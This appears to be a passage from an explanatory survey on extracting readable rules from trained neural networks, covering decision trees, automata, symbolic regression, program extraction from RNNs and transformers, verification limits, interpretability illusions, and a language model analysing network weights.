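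The conjecture identifies tasks on which transformers are likely to succeed, but does not guarantee success. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues characterise a class of functions and prove that an idealised learner will eventually identify them from sufficiently long training inputs. This learner chooses the transformer that minimises a measure of complexity among those that fit the data. The theorem does not prove that gradient descent will make the same choice, but in experiments on a range of tasks, the theory predicted well which tasks real transformers could extend to longer inputs.

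The rules that are short for a transformer may differ from those that are short for a person. Parity, for example, takes one sentence to explain but has no short program in Zhou and colleagues' language. How easily people can understand a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a transformer will generalise it.

### What a legible rule is evidence for

A network can generalise perfectly with a solution that no person would write. Some networks that add modulo 23 use hundreds of hidden units whose errors cancel, and they are right on every pair of numbers. Rules that anyone can apply can also fail, as "copy cell 5" and "a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one" both do on inputs that their training data did not cover. A network generalises if its function agrees with the true rule on new inputs, and neither a regular mechanism nor a short description guarantees that agreement.

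A short description can still be good evidence if there is an independent reason to expect the true rule to be short in the same language, and if the training data distinguish that rule from other short ones. Suppose we know that cell 4 depends only on its two neighbours. If the strips are random, the chance that a particular combination of neighbours is missing from 20 examples is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so the chance that any of the four is missing is at most 1.3 per cent. A two-neighbour rule that fits all 20 examples is then very probably the true one. But if cell 3 is always off, two of the four combinations never appear, so four different rules fit the data even after a million examples.

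A legible rule can also be checked against what people know about cases that the training data leave out. A physicist can reject the formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for gravity without testing it on new orbits, because it does not contain distance. Likewise, someone who knows that an automaton is local can reject a rule that makes cell 4 depend on cell 9. But this check applies to the network only if the rule also describes what the network does in those cases.

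## Can a rule be read out of a trained network?

Researchers can sometimes turn a trained network into a short rule, but only if what the network computes has a short description. Rule extraction means finding a formula, decision tree, program or other description that a person can read and that matches what the network does. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) surveys 132 methods for doing this.

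### Three measures of an extracted rule

An extracted rule's fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the network, and its accuracy is how often it gives the right answer. Its comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand and apply it, which researchers often measure by the rule's length.

Even a very short rule can score differently on fidelity and accuracy. Suppose a network has learned the shortcut on the strip of cells, so it computes cell 4 from cells 5 and 9 instead of cells 3 and 5. Two descriptions of the network score as follows.

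| Cell 4 turns on when exactly one is on of | Fidelity, doubled strips | Fidelity, random strips | Accuracy, random strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| cells 3 and 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| cells 5 and 9 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The description that uses cells 3 and 5 is correct for the task but does not describe what the network does. A researcher who tested only on doubled strips could not detect this mismatch, and would probably prefer this description because it looks sensible.

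A rule that is more accurate than the network is a warning sign, because it may describe the task better than it describes the network. If a network gets 95 per cent of yes-or-no answers right and a rule agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, the rule's accuracy can be anywhere from 90 to 100 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent if the rule disagrees with the network exactly where the network is wrong.

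When a network's solution is irregular, making an extracted rule easier to understand makes it less faithful to the network. Cell 4 has 2^4096 possible functions, but there are fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so fewer than one function in 10^900 has a description that short. Rules can still be extracted because trained networks are not random choices from this set, and many architectures favour simple functions.

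### Growing a decision tree

In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published Trepan, a method that describes a network as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests on the input, in which each result leads to another test or to a final output. Trepan needs only the network's outputs, not its weights:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and label them with its outputs, whether or not these are right.
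2. Choose the test that best separates inputs with different labels. If few inputs reach this point in the tree, generate more that pass the earlier tests, and run the network on them too.
3. Extend the tree next at the point where this should raise fidelity most.
4. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit.

Decision trees often run short of examples in their deeper branches. If 1,000 examples split evenly at each test, only about 31 reach each branch after five tests. The extra inputs in step 2 solve this problem because the network can label as many as the method needs. Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees closely matched the networks and were still readable.

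The size of a tree depends on which tests it may use. Trepan allows tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions are true", and two such tests are enough to express the rule of Conway's Game of Life. A cell will be alive at the next step if at least three of the nine cells in its 3×3 square are alive now, unless at least four of its eight neighbours are. If each test could examine only one cell, no branch could cover more than two of the 140 arrangements of the square that lead to a live cell, so the tree would need at least 70 branches ending in "alive".

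A tree that chooses one test at a time can also miss a simple rule. On random strips, cell 4 turns on half the time regardless of whether cell 3 is on, and also regardless of whether cell 5 is on, so neither cell 3 nor cell 5 looks useful until the tree has tested the other.

### Building an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another as it reads each symbol, then accepts or rejects the whole sequence. For example, parity needs only two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a way to build such a machine from a recurrent network.

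They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. One asks whether a particular sequence is accepted, which only requires running the network. The other asks whether a proposed automaton is completely right and, if not, for a counterexample. Nobody can settle this by trying every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it:

1. Divide the network's possible internal states into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state of a second automaton.
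2. Search for a sequence on which the two automata disagree.
3. Run the network on that sequence. If the proposed automaton is wrong, return the sequence to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, so split one and search again.
4. Stop when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so the final automaton has no more states than the network's behaviour requires. The two automata can still agree with each other while both differ from the network.

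On seven standard small languages, the method recovered the right automaton from each network in under two seconds. In a larger test with 54 randomly generated automata, it recovered 36 exactly.

The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training sequences and all 2,000 test sequences correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

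Weiss and colleagues could not extract a good automaton from this network. The best attempt had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training sequences was close to chance. They suspect that no small automaton describes what the network had learned. The failed extraction still showed that a network with perfect test scores had not learned the short rule.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

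Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) made the search easier by dividing the network into parts and fitting a formula to each separately. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, fitting them together means considering 10^18 combinations, compared with two billion formulas when they are fitted separately.

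Their networks predicted how particles accelerate. One part of each network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. Forces on a particle also add up, so the messages could represent forces, though the training data doesn't specify what the forces are.

Whether they did depended on how the team limited the messages. For two-dimensional simulations, the table shows the share of the variation in the strongest message components that the true forces explained.

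| Force between particles | 100 components, no penalty | 2 components | 100 components, penalty on absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

With 100 unrestricted components, the network could mix the forces across the message in many ways, because the next part of the network could undo the mixing. The penalty pushed most components towards zero. The remaining components were combinations of the true forces, except in the simulations with charges. Symbolic regression could then search for the force law.

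Cranmer and colleagues also studied a simulation of dark matter, where nobody knew the right formula. They extracted a new one from a trained network that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures. The formula did better than the network on data unlike the training data.

This makes the formula useful to astronomers but less convincing as a description of the network. The method's last step refits the formula's constants to the original data, which can make the formula more accurate but less faithful to the network. The result also depended heavily on the network's structure. When researchers applied symbolic regression to the transformer that predicted planetary orbits, which had no separate part for forces, they got a different formula from each sample.

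### Turning a recurrent network into code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that turns a recurrent network into a whole Python program rather than a formula.

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, training five copies at each size tried.
2. Simplify the weights with changes that leave the outputs the same, then round weights that are very close to whole numbers.
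3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Find short formulas for how these labels change with each input and how they determine the output.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters that encoded the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program was the usual method of adding one column at a time.

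Step 2 made programs much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the unsimplified program used starting values such as 198, −11 and 483 and mixed its five variables at every step. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up. Both programs compute the same function, so the first was hard to read only because of its coordinates.

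MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed during extraction. Some networks had hidden states too noisy to sort into exact clusters. Others, such as those trained to find the most common number so far, appeared to store continuous quantities, whereas MIPS assumes a fixed set of states.

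### Translating a transformer into a program

Transformers are harder to translate because information can take many paths through their layers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate all these paths, then remove those that do not matter. Their programs use a version of RASP, the small language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations.

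The full translation is exact if the transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale its internal activity, can be replaced by linear ones, but it can be very long. A four-layer transformer that found the most common character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed each part that had little effect on the output and replaced learned tables of numbers with standard operations where possible. This left three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

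Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90 per cent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two outputs agree at every position scored during training.

Extraction worked mainly on transformers that also handled inputs longer than those in training. Among algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting, eight had transformers that generalised in this way, and the method could translate them. It failed on all the transformers that did not generalise. Of seventeen simple formal languages, fourteen had transformers that generalised, and the method succeeded for nine of those. It failed for the other three languages, which had no such transformers.

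These results support the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program for the task. A failed translation is weaker evidence that no such program exists, since the method also failed on five languages where the transformer did generalise. For example, it recovered programs for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not three deep, where the linear replacement for the normalisation steps did not work.

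### Why checking a rule is hard

All these methods test fidelity on a sample of inputs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to check a rule on every input. He considered rules that link a condition on the input to a condition on the output, such as "if the first input is between 1 and 2, the output is at least 1".

Deciding whether a ReLU network follows a rule on every input is co-NP-complete. Confirming that a given input breaks the rule is quick, but no known method can always find such an input, or prove that none exists, in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe no such method is possible.

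The difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns the hidden units can have. For a single pattern, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule. But 300 hidden units can have up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, and large networks have millions of units.

This result concerns the worst case, so researchers cannot expect one checking method to work on every large network. A rule may still be easy to check on a particular network, especially if most units are always on or always off. Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. If a million random inputs all obey the rule, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rule fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs from the same source.

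Wurm also proved that if the inputs and outputs are continuous, a finite list of such rules can determine a ReLU network's function completely only if that function is constant. Suppose a network doubles its input. One rule might be that inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 give outputs between 0.8 and 1, but slightly different functions satisfy it too. Shorter intervals make the possible differences smaller but don't eliminate them. The formula "output = 2 × input" does determine the function, because it relates each output directly to its input, which Wurm's rules cannot do.

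### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its internal activity varies most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

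They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the numbers that the second attention layer uses to select which earlier bracket to match.

The simplified transformers, reduced to four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements, but on new arrangements they often differed and did worse. A researcher who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the originals generalised.

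Another simplification made each position attend only to the bracket with the highest score, instead of spreading some attention over others. The simplified version matched the original network except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and therefore closer to the ideal rule.

A feature's strength inside a network need not reflect its importance. Suppose an easy feature takes the values +10 and −10 in a network's activity, and a harder, unrelated feature takes the values +1 and −1. The easy feature accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, so a summary that keeps 99 per cent can lose the hard feature completely. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a real example. When the researchers kept only two directions of activity, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a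 hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers trained on Java code. Simplified versions of the models matched the originals less well on other programming languages, particularly when predicting a name that had appeared earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified the attention component that mattered most for predicting repeated names, those predictions matched the original model's in 75 per cent of cases on Java and in as few as 61 per cent on another language.

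### Using an explanation to prove something

A proof can show whether an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour on every input. Suppose a network turns cell 4 on when a certain score is positive, and we think the score depends almost entirely on cells 3 and 5. From the weights, we calculate that the other ten cells can change the score by at most 0.2 in total. We then check the four combinations of cells 3 and 5. If these two cells alone put the score on the correct side of zero by at least 0.5 in every combination, the network is right on all 4,096 strips, and we don't need to check each strip separately.

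An incomplete explanation gives a weaker guarantee. If two hidden units copy cell 9 and their contributions of +3 and −3 cancel, a calculation that treats each unit separately must allow for a change of 3 in either direction. The proof then fails, even though the network is right. It succeeds if the explanation also states that the two units always cancel. Such proofs favoured Wu and colleagues' account of permutation networks over the coset account.

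A proof about an extracted rule may not hold for the network itself. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the addition program they extracted is correct for all binary numbers. This proof does not cover the network, whose hidden states only approximate the whole numbers in the program.

### Can a language model read the weights?

Language models can now do some of this analysis. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks involving the weights of small networks. Astra could write and run analysis programs and run the network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It passed 83 per cent of the 1,461 scored attempts.

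Its results depended on where the weights came from and what determined the right answer. Most tasks came in versions of increasing difficulty.

| Weights | Answer depends on real data Astra did not see | Share failed | Pass rate, easiest to hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a program | No | 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Learned | No | 6% | 100% to 84% |
| Learned | Yes | 31% | 78% to 55% |

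Some of the program-written networks were hard to read. One type contained several counters, and Astra had to work out how long each output took to repeat. In one network, two counters repeated every 152 and 428 steps, so they coincided every 16,264 steps, and each coincidence drove a chain of four more counters. One output therefore repeated only after 26,966,815,349,760 steps. Astra found the counters in the weights and calculated the answer without running the network.

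The tasks do not isolate legibility, so the table cannot establish that program-written weights are legible and learned weights are not. A program-written network contains a design for Astra to find, and the answer follows exactly from the weights. Many of the learned networks classified photographs, and the answer depended on photographs that Astra never received. Every photograph task that supplied weights used learned ones, so the researchers could not fully determine whether Astra failed because the weights were learned or because the photographs were missing.

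Most tasks also did not require finding a rule. Seven of the ten categories involved building or changing a network, for example by repairing, merging or compressing it. The reading tasks involved finding particular facts. In one, Astra had to work out which breed each shuffled output stood for in a network that recognises twelve breeds of cat and dog. Someone could understand every step of the network's calculation without knowing which output meant "pug".

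The decline with difficulty also needs careful interpretation. The researchers built the harder versions to find where Astra would start to fail. They counted a failure only if they could show that a permitted solution existed, which excluded 149 failed attempts. Including those attempts would make the pass rate 76 per cent.

The researchers took 30 attempts from ten tasks where Astra had done worst and gave them to other models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29, compared with 13 for the original Astra. On the 15 that depended on unseen photographs, the newer model passed 14 and the original passed 1. Choosing cases where Astra had done badly exaggerates the improvement, but the newer model's success shows that the learned weights contained enough information and that the original Astra had failed to use it.

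Some failures came from unchecked assumptions. In one merging task, Astra noticed that many hidden units could never receive a negative input, because their input features and weights were never negative. ReLU therefore never changed these units' values, so Astra could replace them with a linear calculation. All 70 scored attempts passed. In another task, Astra made the same simplification without proving that the inputs were never negative. In one failed attempt, all 83 simplified units received negative inputs on real photographs. The merged network lost 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points of accuracy on its two groups of breeds, and restoring the ReLUs removed both losses.

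Astra had tested some of its failed merges on artificial images, where the error did not show up. As in Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the description matched the network on the inputs used to check it and failed on others.

### Making networks easier to read

Ciatto and colleagues note that many experts have found that models that are easier to interpret tend to predict less well. The experiments on extraction suggest that how much worse they predict depends on whether the constraint suits the task.

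In Cranmer and colleagues' simulations, the networks with a sparsity penalty on their messages usually predicted best, and the researchers recovered the forces from them in six of eight cases. In the ResNet-18 experiment, however, training with a method that favoured sparse weights led to worse generalisation than ordinary gradient descent.

Limiting the size of a network has other drawbacks. Cranmer and colleagues' networks with only two or three message components revealed the forces in all eight simulations, but predicted less accurately than those with the penalty when training time was limited. The researcher also has to know how many components the force has. MIPS doesn't require the right size to be known in advance, but finds it by training many networks. Small networks can also be unreliable to train, as the minimal ReLU networks for Life were.

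A stricter approach is to allow only weights that correspond to a readable program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes transformers constrained during training so that their weights always compile into valid RASP programs. Their variables take values from fixed categories, and their attention either selects an item or ignores it. This makes the program easy to extract, but the network lacks the graded attention and continuous variables that ordinary transformers use.

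Training can also encourage regularity without requiring it. Sheppard and colleagues did this by penalising irregular hidden units, which degraded the butterfly picture only slightly but required training a second network. A constraint that suits one rule can prevent a network from learning another. For example, Yildirim's fixed-length internal vectors suited modular addition but not permutations.
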